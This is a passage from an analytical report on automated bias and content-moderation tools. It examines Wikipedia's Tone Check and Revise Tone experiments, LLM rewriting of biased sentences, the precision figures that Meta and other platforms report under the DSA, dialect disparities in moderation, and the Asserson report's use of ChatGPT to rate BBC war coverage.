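The test randomly assigned newcomers and other inexperienced editors to see Tone Check or not. The model also evaluated the control group's text but showed them no prompt, so researchers could compare edits that triggered the prompt with edits that would have triggered it. If they had compared all edits, the many that never trigger the model would have hidden most of the effect. *Reference Check AB Test Analysis* describes the Foundation's use of the same design for an earlier prompt that asks newcomers to add sources.

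The main outcomes were whether published additions were free of biased language, whether they were reverted, and whether people finished the edits they started. The team also set five guardrails to check for harm, covering edit quality, completion, abandoned edits, blocked users and false positives. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* lists what the team would do in each case.

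| Result | Planned response |
|---|---|
| Completion falls by 20% or more | Pause the rollout, then limit the number of prompts or redesign them |
| Reverts or blocks increase | Pause and look for patterns of abuse |
| More additions are free of biased language and survive 48 hours | Expand |
| More additions are free of biased language, but reverts increase | Pause and check whether the model is missing bias |
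| Language does not improve, but nothing gets worse | Pause and investigate |

Under these rules, a tool that did no harm but had no benefit would not go ahead, which is a stricter standard than many software launches meet. The rules also make it harder to pick out a favorable number afterward and call the test a success. But only the completion rule includes a figure, and it allows a large drop. If 68% of people normally finish their edits, completion could fall to 55% before the team had to pause.

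A more serious weakness of the biased-language measure is that the Wikimedia Foundation used the Tone Check model itself to decide whether published text was biased. If a writer changes a sentence just enough that the model no longer flags it, the change counts as an improvement even if the sentence is no more neutral.

Reverts are a better measure because people make them, and they serve as a check on the model in the fourth row of the table. But they cannot resolve the volunteers' main objection, because if the prompt taught promoters to write more subtly, patrollers would miss more of their edits, reverts would fall, and both measures would appear to improve. A better test would be for experienced editors to rate a random sample of published additions from both groups without knowing which writers had seen the prompt.

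The false-positive guardrail counts people who declined to revise their text and said the advice was irrelevant. This relies on newcomers' judgment, although the tool exists because many of them do not know the policy. The measure can overcount errors because promoters have a reason to call a correct flag irrelevant, and it misses errors when newcomers follow mistaken advice.

### Early figures and the rollout

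The Wikimedia Foundation's *Report on Tone Check leading indicators* gives provisional results from September 8 to 22, 2025. The team used them to look for serious problems, not to judge whether the prompt worked.

| Early measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Published additions for which the prompt appeared | 125 of 1,377 (9%) |
| Edits completed, with the prompt | 66.7% |
| Edits completed, control group | 68.3% |
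| Revert rate compared with the control group, desktop | 5.3% lower |
| Revert rate compared with the control group, mobile | 19% lower |
| Published edits with at least one declined prompt | 57% |
| Users blocked after publishing an edit with a prompt | Less than 1% |

These percentages come from small samples. If the 125 published edits are the 66.7% that people completed, the prompt group had about 190 edits. With a control group of similar size, the margin of error on the difference in completion would be nearly ten points either way. The results therefore make a fall large enough to trigger the pause unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one. The mobile result is weaker still, because the report's other percentages imply that only about 25 to 35 of the 125 edits came from mobile devices. At that size, a 19% reduction means one or two fewer reverts.

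Edits that people revised after seeing the prompt were reverted about half as often as edits in the control group. This comparison exaggerates the benefit if people who take advice are also more careful in other ways. The desktop and mobile comparisons in the table are fairer because they include people who ignored the prompt.

Writers declined at least one prompt in 63.8% of published desktop edits that had prompts, compared with 39% on mobile. These rates are hard to interpret because the model may have been wrong more often on desktop, or writers there may have been more willing to disagree with it. The team planned to compare the reasons writers gave for declining, which could help distinguish between these explanations.

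The team considered lowering the model's threshold so that the prompt would appear on more edits, but decided against it because changing the threshold mid-test would have made the final results harder to interpret. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Run experiment to evaluate impact of changing Tone Check model's confidence threshold* leaves the question to a later experiment.

According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Offer Tone Check as default-on feature at partner wikis*, the launch on the three Wikipedias depended on the test's outcome. After completing a final report, the Foundation scheduled the launch for the week of March 23, 2026, and has since marked it as done. The task of extending the prompt to all Wikipedias remains open. The decision to launch implies that the team considered the final results good enough, but neither that decision nor the September figures show how much the prompt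 improved newcomers' writing.

### Revise Tone

A related feature, Revise Tone, applies the same model to articles already online. It shows newcomers a passage that may be biased and helps them rewrite it. Its designers looked for ways to make clear that the suggestion came from a language model and could be wrong (Wikimedia Foundation, *Research & Design*).

The Wikimedia Foundation tested Revise Tone on the Arabic, English, French and Portuguese Wikipedias, giving half of users access from March 31, 2026. The Foundation's *Revise Tone Structured Task* reports that newcomers' task completion rate was 38.7% higher than with the default copyediting task, with no decrease in edit quality. The test ended on July 9, when the feature became available to everyone on those four Wikipedias. The Foundation plans to add it to more Wikipedias.

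This is good evidence that newcomers are more likely to finish the new task, though the size of the increase may be an overestimate. The team published its results as soon as they reached statistical significance. If it checked repeatedly and stopped at the first significant result, it was more likely to stop when chance had inflated the increase, unless the analysis corrected for this. The figure is also relative, so the share of newcomers who finished could have risen from 10% to 13.9% or from 50% to 69.4%, which would have very different practical value.

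A newcomer completes the task by publishing any change, so completion does not measure neutrality. Someone could replace "legendary" with "renowned," which is no more neutral, or delete "award-winning" from an article about an architect who had won a major award, which would make the text less informative. Newcomers may also finish more tasks because a highlighted passage is easier to deal with than a whole article that needs copyediting.

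The finding on edit quality rules out only some of these problems. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Product Analytics* gives the project's goal as increasing "constructive" edits, meaning those that nobody reverts within 48 hours. If the quality result uses the same standard, it shows that other editors did not undo these changes more often. An editor might well leave "renowned" in place, since it is no worse than what it replaced. To measure neutrality, the Foundation could show experienced editors the old and new versions in random order and ask which was more neutral and whether either had lost information.

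### When LLMs apply the neutrality policy

Both features leave the rewriting to a person. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs could detect and correct biased edits themselves. The study used pairs of sentences from Wikipedia edits made between 2004 and 2019. Each pair contained a sentence an editor had considered biased and that editor's more neutral version.

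In the detection test, GPT-3.5, Mistral Medium and an early-2024 version of GPT-4 labeled single sentences as biased or neutral. Half of the sentences were biased, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best combination of model and instructions reached 64% accuracy. Giving the models the text of Wikipedia's policy, or ten labeled examples, did not significantly change any model's accuracy.

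GPT-3.5 flagged too many sentences and Mistral too few, while GPT-4 erred about equally in both directions. When one sentence reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, GPT-4 treated "hypocrite" as the writer's own opinion, much as RoBERTa did with Netanyahu's words in the tests by Banik and colleagues.

Part of the low score may come from the labels, which count an editor's version of a sentence as neutral even if the editor fixed one loaded word and left another. The models' accuracy on these supposedly neutral sentences was only 53%, but they may have been right to flag some of them.

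In the second test, GPT-4 rewrote 200 biased sentences under four sets of instructions, and the researchers compared its changes with the editors'. The counts below leave out common words such as "the."

| Average per sentence | Wikipedia editors | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Words removed | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| Words added | 1.4 | 8.0 |

GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. It also mostly added words, whereas editors mostly cut them. Telling it to change only what was necessary helped somewhat. With the simpler of two methods, this instruction raised the share of GPT-4's removals that matched the editors' from 37% to 47%, but lowered the share of the editors' removals that GPT-4 also made from 77% to 67%.

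The researchers then showed 147 US crowdworkers pairs of rewrites, one by an editor and one by GPT-4, without saying which was which. The crowdworkers chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. Fluency may have influenced their judgment of neutrality, because GPT-4 also corrected grammar and style. In one case, an editor deleted only the word "unfortunately," while GPT-4 made many other changes.

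GPT-4 sometimes seemed to follow the policy more closely. When an article said a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions, an editor strengthened the claim to "treats," while one of GPT-4's versions read "claims to treat." But GPT-4 also replaced the word "noted," used to describe a photographer, with a longer phrase that broke the policy just as badly.

The crowdworkers' preference suggests that ordinary readers might like GPT-4's rewrites, but not that the rewrites were suitable for Wikipedia. Crowdworkers had a short introduction to the policy and did not need to check facts. Volunteers would have to check every added word against a source, so a rewrite that readers prefer could still create more work. Tone Check avoids this extra work by asking the writer, who may know the source, to make the change. Newer LLMs would probably detect bias better than the three in this study,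 but users would still need to test whether they change other parts of a sentence.

### What would not carry over to a newsroom or a platform

Tone Check relies on a written rule that applies to all Wikipedia editors. Newspaper columns and social media posts can take sides, so a prompt that correctly calls a sentence subjective may give their writers no reason to change it. A newsroom could use a similar prompt on news reports, but it would need its own definition of acceptable wording and labels from its own editors. Wikipedia's model would be a poor substitute because an encyclopedia has little use for the vivid description that a good reporter includes on purpose.

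Mistakes also do less harm on Wikipedia. Any later reader can fix a promotional sentence that the model misses, and the writer can decline to change a fair one that it flags. A newspaper can correct a story online, but most of its readers will have seen only the first version. On a platform that removes posts automatically, a writer can lose a whole post to a false positive.

A volunteer can also decline the advice without risking a job. A reporter may feel less free to decline if an editor can see every declined prompt, and the prompt would then work more like an order. A newsroom could reduce this pressure by keeping individual responses private and giving editors only the totals.

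Wikipedia gets a continuous supply of human judgments from reverts, which made the randomized test much easier to run. Newsrooms have no close equivalent, because editors change articles before publication for length, style and legal risk as well as bias. Platforms have user reports, but people may report a post because they disagree with it.

Wikipedia's volunteers have unusual power over the tool. They could read the test plan, object before the launch and ask for control over the threshold and the pages where the prompt appears. A commercial platform could also publish its decision rules, but it earns money when people post, so it would have a financial reason to weaken a prompt that improved the tone of posts but reduced their number.

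## Automated moderation on large platforms and its error rates

Large social media platforms use software to check enormous numbers of posts for hate, threats, nudity and spam. The software often removes posts before anyone complains. There appears to be no documented case of a large platform removing, demoting or labeling posts because a detector found news bias.

### The nearest thing to moderation for news bias

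Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sorts its rules under violence, safety, objectionable content, and integrity and authenticity. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) has no category for slanted news. The closest rule, described in a Meta disclosure about disinformation, bans ads containing material that outside fact-checkers have rated "Missing context." That rating could cover selection bias, such as a Millbrook report that omits the budget gap, but people decide whether it applies.

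Platforms do not publish everything that affects how widely a post spreads, so outsiders cannot rule out a quiet demotion for slant.

Hate-speech and toxicity classifiers provide the closest large-scale evidence on how automated bias detectors might perform. The comparison is limited because a platform can define hate speech and train reviewers to apply the definition, but no platform has a comparable rule on slant. Framing bias may also take a whole article to recognize, whereas a slur can break the rules in one sentence. Hate-speech classifiers still show how errors increase with volume and how annotators' mistakes end up in a model. A news-bias detector would probably make more errors, because even trained annotators agree only modestly about bias.

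### Meta's estimates of its mistakes

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would remove less content in order to make fewer mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats an estimate from December 2024 that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. The company was removing millions of pieces of content every day that month. The estimate excluded action against large spam attacks.

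Meta kept searching for illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and fraud, but began to rely more on user reports for less severe ones. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* quotes Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, who wrote that scanning automatically for every violation had caused "too many mistakes."

Meta has since published several measures of its progress. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the US figure. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first global figures, and *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) updates them.

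| Period | What Meta reported |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10–20% of removals may have been mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Weekly mistakes in the US had fallen by more than 75% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Global precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | The mistake rate was steady, except that a bug briefly more than doubled false positives |
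| End of June 2026 | Global precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram |

The 75% fall is in the number of mistakes, while precision is the share of removals that were correct. A company that removes half as many posts will make about half as many mistakes even if its software is no more accurate. According to EMARKETER, Meta's removals of hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, so some of the improvement probably came from removing fewer posts.

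About one in ten removals on Facebook was wrong in late 2025, which matches the lower end of the December 2024 estimate. The two figures may cover different kinds of content, so the match does not prove that accuracy stayed the same.

### What the precision figure leaves out

Meta estimates precision by having reviewers label samples of content it has already acted on (*Precision*, 2025). Two reviewers may label the same item, with a third to break ties. This protects against careless mistakes but not against a misunderstanding that all three share. Reviewers may also anchor on the original decision, since Meta acted on every item in the sample.

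The measure covers most but not all enforcement actions on posts. It counts pieces of content, so it does not show how many people wrongly lost an account. It also leaves out harmful posts that Meta missed.

The figure is also weak because it averages very different kinds of content. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes how the company estimates precision for each type of violation, multiplies each error rate by the number of removals and adds up the results. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, in the conservative outlet *The Post Millennial*, reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day across both platforms.

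If no more than 10% of Facebook removals were wrong, 36.5 million mistakes imply at least 365 million removals. Most of these were probably spam, since Meta acted on 366 million pieces of spam in the first quarter of 2025. If Meta's precision was 92% on that spam but only 50% on the 3.4 million pieces of hateful conduct, its overall precision would be 91.6%, barely lower than for spam alone.

Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. The mistakes are the same ones as in the 10% figure, but measured as a share of the hundreds of billions of items people posted, most of which nobody would consider removing.

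### The division of work between AI and people

In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI would take over more enforcement over the next few years and that it would rely less on outside contractors. People would still write the rules, evaluate the software and make the highest-risk decisions. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts as an example.

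By June 2026, AI was handling half of Meta's content review tasks, and the company hoped to reach 90% by the end of the year, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Although that headline refers to staff, the figures are for tasks. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) adds that the target applies to specific content formats.

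Meta compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and promises to use the model only if it consistently beats existing methods. In one early test, AI caught twice as much sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The result is encouraging, but Meta gives neither the sample size nor the original error rate. Sexual solicitation is also probably easier to define than hateful conduct, let alone news bias.

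Meta now also uses AI to help measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. The company credits LLMs with reducing adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. The change in measurement may account for part of that fall, because if similar models remove posts and check what is left, both may miss the same violations.

### What the EU requires platforms to report

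The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must break these figures down by official EU language. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) found that many platforms gave no clear account of how they compiled their statistics. Common reporting rules took effect on July 1, 2025, and the European Commission (2025) expects them to make reports easier to compare.

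Platforms use the new template to report the accuracy, precision and recall of automated removals and the method behind each figure. According to Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison's *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), the template does not define what platforms should count as accurate. All three work at Meta, but their paper is theoretical and does not evaluate any company.

A platform could estimate the accuracy of its removals by checking a random sample or by counting every removal that nobody has overturned as correct. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Users appeal 20 of the wrongful removals, and the platform restores 15 of those posts. The second method gives an accuracy of 98.5%, although true precision is 90%. If the platform had restored only five posts, its reported accuracy would have risen to 99.5%.

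The DSA also does not require platforms to commit to a maximum error rate, only to disclose their error rate. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms set a target in advance, independently of complaint results, so that outsiders can check whether they met it.

### Why the reported rates are hard to compare

The first reports under the new rules cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the overall figures from eight platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The last column below, calculated from those figures, shows what share of the tested content must have broken the rules if a platform used the standard definitions and the same content for all three measures.

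| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 75% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | About 75% |
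| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% | About 59% |

According to TikTok's figures, for every 100 violating items, the software misses 6.2 and wrongly flags about 2.3 acceptable ones, making 8.5 errors. Errors make up 8.2% of everything tested, so violating items must account for 8.2 ÷ 8.5, or about 96%, of the test.

TikTok probably tested content that had already been flagged, because 96% of the test content was violations, a share too high for ordinary posts. Such a test would leave out violations that nobody noticed, so TikTok's recall of 93.8% is not comparable with Facebook's 52%, and TikTok may not be better at finding harmful posts.

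The high accuracy figures for Facebook and Instagram say little either. When 99% of posts are acceptable, software that removes nothing is 99% accurate.

Snapchat's figures cannot all describe the same content under the usual definitions. The company may have averaged results from different countries or used different samples. YouTube's recall for user content implies that its software missed more than 660 violations for each one it caught, while its recall for ads is almost perfect. This gap seems more likely to come from different definitions of recall than from such a large difference in performance.

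Platforms also report inconsistently on which decisions are automated. Facebook and Instagram report extensive automated moderation, but in the EU's public database of individual decisions they mark none as fully automated. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which decisions an error rate for automated removals covers.

### One error rate at scale

In the EU in the second half of 2025, Facebook reported taking about 172 million actions against violations of its terms that it had found itself. How many of these actions were mistakes depends heavily on which of Meta's precision figures applies.

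| Precision | Wrongful actions in six months | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 96%, from the DSA report | 6.9 million | 37,000 |
| 90%, from the global report | 17.2 million | 93,000 |

Neither figure fits exactly, because the DSA figure covers automated removals, while the global one also covers decisions by human reviewers and posts outside the EU. Even by the lower estimate, Facebook has tens of thousands of mistakes a day to correct.

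The number of actions can also be uncertain. TikTok listed 259 million comparable actions in its report but only 169 million in the EU database, although Trujillo and colleagues point out that the two figures should match. At TikTok's reported precision, the estimated number of mistakes is 6.2 million using the report's count and 4.1 million using the database's.

### Dialects and languages

An average error rate can hide much higher rates for particular groups. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive when they were written in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak.

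Annotators in a study by Sap and colleagues were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told that it was probably in African American English. Without that context, an annotator may mistake a friendly expression for an insult, and a model trained on the resulting labels can learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of abuse.

The usual accuracy test may miss this error because it compares the model's output with labels from the same annotators. To find it, a platform would need labels from people who know the dialect and can see the surrounding conversation.

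Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to review its moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. The 2022 review found that Meta had wrongly removed more content in Arabic, relative to the number of users, and had missed more violations in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Some Arabic posts may also have gone to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. The review found no evidence of deliberate bias, but the effect on users was unequal.

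Newer systems still treat groups differently. In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes tested seven systems, including LLMs and specialized moderation tools, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems often disagreed about the same sentence, and they disagreed more about some groups than others. The protection a group receives may therefore depend on which system a platform chooses. The study tested how systems treat people mentioned in a sentence, so it does not show whether the dialect problem has been solved. The artificial sentences also lacked the context that real posts have.

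In January 2025, the digital-rights group EFF (2025) cited reports that some of Meta's moderation mistakes had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. Such reports can identify a problem but do not give the moderation system's error rate.

Meta's 2026 announcement describes AI that covers languages spoken by 98% of people online and understands regional slang. The test results it gives cover scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, and are not broken down by language or dialect. In their DSA reports, Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, but X covered only seven, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country. Arabic and Hebrew are not official EU languages, and the DSA reporting template does not separate dialects. These reports therefore cannot show whether the disparities found in 2019 and 2022 have narrowed.

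### What appeals reveal and conceal

During the DSA's first two years, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million, according to European Commission figures cited by Agarwal and colleagues. Appeals therefore correct many decisions, but the reversal rate is not a reliable estimate of the error rate across all moderation decisions, because people with a strong case may be more likely to appeal.

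Successful appeals can establish a minimum number of mistaken removals. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that removes one million posts and later restores 47,000 on appeal. If its target was for no more than 3% of removals to be mistakes, it missed that target unless more than 36% of the restorations were themselves mistakes. Removals that were not appealed could only add to the number of mistakes.

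This calculation works only if the restored posts come from the same million and the second reviewer applies the same rules to the same evidence. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that the company also restores posts when circumstances change, and those cases should not count as mistakes.

A low number of successful appeals is much weaker evidence. Some users do not know how to appeal or do not think it is worth the effort. Meta does not allow appeals in cases of extreme safety concern. The second reviewer may also share the first one's misunderstanding of a dialect. For these reasons, independent experts commissioned by Facebook warned in 2019 against using reversals as the only public measure of accuracy, according to DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*.

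Independent dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. They reviewed only about 1,800 disputes, and users chose which ones to bring, so the rate cannot be applied to moderation as a whole.

Using AI for appeals could make shared errors more common. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who wrongly lose an account can often appeal only to more AI. Meta's policy is that people make the final decision in such cases. Both could be true if users must get past an automated system before reaching a person.

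### Wrongful removals and missed harm

Reducing wrongful removals usually means missing more harmful posts. Taken at face value, Facebook's DSA figures mean that its software catches 52 of every 100 violations and wrongly removes about two acceptable posts in the process. Human reviewers may later find some of the 48 violations it misses.

Moderation errors differ in how much harm they do, so comparing the 48 with the two does not show that Facebook should remove more. A missed piece of spam may waste a few seconds, while a missed threat can put someone in danger. A wrongful removal can drive customers away from a small business or silence a witness to a war. Platforms need different thresholds for different harms, and they cannot set them all from a single error rate.

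Meta reported that the amount of violating content stayed roughly stable in most categories after it reduced enforcement in 2025. SMEX, a Lebanese digital-rights organization, argues that the figures probably do not reflect conditions on the platforms, because Meta also changed how it assesses violations such as hate speech. If a company stops counting certain insults as violations, users can see more of them while the official figure stays flat. An independent team could test this by applying the old and new rules to the same random sample of posts.

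User reports give a rough check on missed harm, much as appeals do on wrongful removals. If a platform correctly removes at most one million posts and users' reports reveal another 140,000 violations, its recall cannot exceed 1 million ÷ 1.14 million, or about 88%. The true figure could be much lower, because users may never report violations they enjoy or do not recognize.

That last problem would be worse for news bias, because readers who share an article's slant may not notice it. The case for automatic removal is also weaker, because a slanted article rarely poses the immediate danger that a threat does, and removing it also removes any accurate reporting it contains. An advisory prompt like Wikipedia's would leave the article available when the detector was wrong.

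## The Asserson report's use of ChatGPT to assess the BBC

In September 2024, a group of lawyers and data scientists accused the BBC of breaking its own editorial guidelines 1,553 times in its coverage of the Israel-Hamas war. Their evidence included thousands of ChatGPT judgments about which side a news item made readers sympathize with. The BBC, which has a duty to report with "due impartiality," rejected the report and called this use of AI "unreliable and unproven." No official body appears to have relied on the AI results since.

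### Who produced the report

Trevor Asserson, a British-Israeli lawyer who has campaigned against the BBC's coverage of Israel since 2000, led the work. Haran Shani-Narkiss, a brain researcher at University College London, ran the data team, which included Oren Tsur, who studies language processing at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. Globes' *Study calls out BBC for anti-Israel bias* reports that about 20 lawyers and 20 data analysts took part, mostly unpaid, and that one businessman covered expenses. Asserson put the cost at £500,000. His new organization, the Campaign for Media Standards, published the report.

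Everyone on the team had personal ties to Israel, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *BBC’s reporting ‘at whim of individual journalists’* (2024). Shani-Narkiss told The Jerusalem Post that his motives were "Zionism" and "justice." He also said that the first members came from across Israeli politics and tried to design experiments that their own opinions could not affect. Their motives justify examining those experiments closely but do not make the results wrong.

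The team collected about nine million words that the BBC published or broadcast between October 7, 2023 and February 7, 2024. According to PPC Land, the material included 1,529 web articles in English, 579 web articles in Arabic, 287 television broadcasts, 73 radio programs and 33 podcast episodes.

### What the lawyers coded and what ChatGPT rated

The lawyers picked out the main rules from about 130 pages of BBC guidelines and looked for a way to test each one. For example, the BBC must tell audiences when it reports under restrictions, so they counted how often its reports from Gaza carried such a warning. Six lawyers reviewed the material, and others rechecked the English part. The lawyers also classified items by sympathy and quoted passages to justify their choices.

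The data team gave GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, one item at a time without naming the outlet. Coconote's *Assessment of BBC Impartiality Methods*, a transcript of an interview with Asserson, Shani-Narkiss and Tsur, describes how the team asked the model whether the text created sympathy for Israel and, as a separate yes-or-no question, whether it created sympathy for Gaza. The model could answer yes to both or to neither. The team then divided the number of items sympathetic to Gaza by the number sympathetic to Israel to get a "sympathy ratio."

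| BBC output | Sympathy ratio (Gaza to Israel) |
|---|---|
| English articles | 1.5 |
| English headlines | 3 |
| Arabic articles, translated | 3 |
| Arabic headlines, translated | 6 |

The team also ran more than 600,000 items from over 1,400 other outlets through the model. The BBC's English service scored somewhat toward the Palestinian side of the scale, and BBC Arabic close to Al Jazeera.

| Claim in the report | Basis |
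|---|---|
| English web articles showed nearly twice as much sympathy for Palestinians as for Israelis | Lawyers' coding and ChatGPT |
| Headlines were twice as lopsided as articles | ChatGPT |
| BBC Arabic was close to Al Jazeera | ChatGPT |
| Of 253 BBC Arabic interviewees, 27% had undisclosed links to Hamas or an affiliated group, or had posted extreme antisemitic content | Research into their backgrounds |
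| The BBC associated Israel with war crimes 592 times and Hamas 98 times | Counts of terms |

The Jewish Chronicle gives lower counts for "war crimes" (127 and 30) and separate counts for "genocide" (283 and 19), so the larger figures may cover several related terms.

The Jerusalem Post's *BBC breaches its own editorial guidelines 1,500 times over Israel-Hamas War* reports that the 1,553 alleged breaches include failures of impartiality, accuracy, editorial values and public interest. Press accounts do not break down the total by the method used to identify the breaches, so it is unclear how many depend on ChatGPT.

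### How well the team checked the model

The researchers reworded the questions to ask about "the Israeli people" and "the Palestinian people," and got similar results. When they asked about the Israeli army and Hamas instead, the army received more sympathy, which suggests that the model did not favor one side regardless of the question. They also replaced "Israel" with "Oz" and "Gaza" with "Narnia" to see whether the names alone affected the answers, and repeated runs to check that the results were stable. These are sensible precautions, and many published studies take fewer. But replacing the names would hardly disguise the conflict in an article that still mentioned Hamas or Tel Aviv.

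In the interview, Asserson describes an "amazing similarity" between the lawyers' percentages and the model's, but he gives no measure of agreement. Matching totals are weak evidence of agreement, because two raters can each call 60 of 100 articles sympathetic to Palestinians but disagree about many individual articles. The lawyers kept their results separate from the data team's until near the end, which prevented copying, but both groups could still have shared assumptions about what counts as sympathy.

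Shani-Narkiss gives only one figure for how often GPT-4 agreed with people, from an experiment on casualties. GPT-4 read about 1,500 articles and answered questions about how many Israelis and Palestinians had been hurt. People read the same articles and, if the casualties were unclear, consulted other BBC articles from that day. GPT-4 and the people agreed in over 70% of cases. GPT-4's errors about Palestinian casualties were evenly split between overestimates and underestimates, but it was about ten times as likely to underestimate Israeli casualties as to overestimate them. The team inferred that the BBC reported Israeli casualties vaguely. They may be right, but the people had information the model lacked, and the experiment did not test whether the model could judge sympathy.

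Shani-Narkiss accepts that GPT-4 makes mistakes but argues that they average out over many items and that any bias would affect every outlet equally. But in his own example, the model might read "Hamas hostages" as a phrase that creates sympathy for Hamas. If it did so every time, the errors would not average out, and they would distort the scores of the outlets that use the phrase most.

The team used a single model to keep the method simple for the lawyers. The choice could matter a great deal, since three models gave the BBC's coverage of the same war very different political labels in *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026).

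| Model | Left | Center or neutral | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12% | 42% | 46% |
| Gemini | 5.8% | 89.3% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek | 49% | 34.5% | 16.5% |

The labels "left" and "right" don't describe positions on this war well, and asking about sympathy may produce more consistent answers. Running the Asserson questions through two or three other models would have shown whether it does.

### The BBC's objections and the team's defense

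In its first reply, in September 2024, the BBC raised "serious questions" about the report's heavy reliance on AI and its interpretation of the guidelines. The BBC objected to counting words "divorced from context" and said its duty was due impartiality, not a "balance of sympathy." A few weeks later, as Deadline reported, the BBC concluded that the methodology did not lead to reliable conclusions.

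Asserson replied that the team had asked ChatGPT only to apply a simple label, never to detect bias, and that people drew the conclusions. He also complained that the BBC had addressed about seven of the report's 27 areas and had supported its rejection of AI with one article about GPT-3.5. He compared this to judging a Formula 1 car by testing a bicycle. GPT-4 was the better model, but it still missed 70% of politically leaning articles in the tests by Lin and colleagues.

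Des Freedman, a media scholar who co-founded the Media Reform Coalition, called the report's view of AI naive. In *BBC, bias and Gaza*, Freedman (2024) quotes the report's description of ChatGPT as "not subject to inherent human subjective judgement" and as an "unbiased proxy" for a casual news audience. He points out that the people who write the questions have opinions, and that the model was trained on text produced partly by news organizations. Asserson's team stresses that GPT-4's training ended before the war and so included no coverage of it, but the training data presumably included a great deal about the preceding decades of conflict.

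Freedman is right that the quoted description is overstated, because a model trained on human writing and given a question that people chose still depends on human judgment. But his argument doesn't show which way GPT-4's answers would lean, or by how much.

When people complain about a program, the BBC often answers that it achieves balance over time. A better argument in the team's defense is that its measure covers four months of output, so it can test that answer in a way that a dispute over one program cannot. The BBC rejected this imperfect measure, but Asserson writes in The Jewish Chronicle's *My forensic report exposes the scale of BBC bias against Israel* (2024) that interviews with current and former BBC staff revealed that the corporation had no method of monitoring its own balance.

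### From a sympathy score to a breach

A sympathy score depends on what happened, which events the BBC covered, how it presented them and any error by the model. The BBC controls only the coverage and presentation. Shani-Narkiss says that a headline about Palestinian mothers mourning their children creates sympathy whichever side the reader supports. It would do so even if the BBC had reported the deaths in the plainest words.

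Ofcom, the UK's broadcasting regulator, defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and the program, so due impartiality does not require equal time or equal sympathy. Freedman argues that sympathy for Palestinians was bound to be higher because, for most of the four months, they were the ones being bombed. Tsur partly agrees, accepting in Ben-Gurion University's *Drs. Oren Tsur and Michael Fire part of team that analyzed BBC* that "the facts themselves dictate the nature of the reporting," but he believes the gaps also reveal problematic framing.

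The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion, since a ratio of 1.5 looks pro-Palestinian when measured against equal sympathy but strongly pro-Israeli when measured against casualties. *Media Coverage of War Victims* (AlShebli, Salvador Casara and Maass, 2025) also used an LLM, on more than 14,000 articles from four outlets over the war's first year. It found that the BBC published about as many stories of Palestinian casualties as of Israeli casualties, although there were about 20 Palestinian casualties for every Israeli one, and therefore concluded that the coverage was biased against Palestinians.

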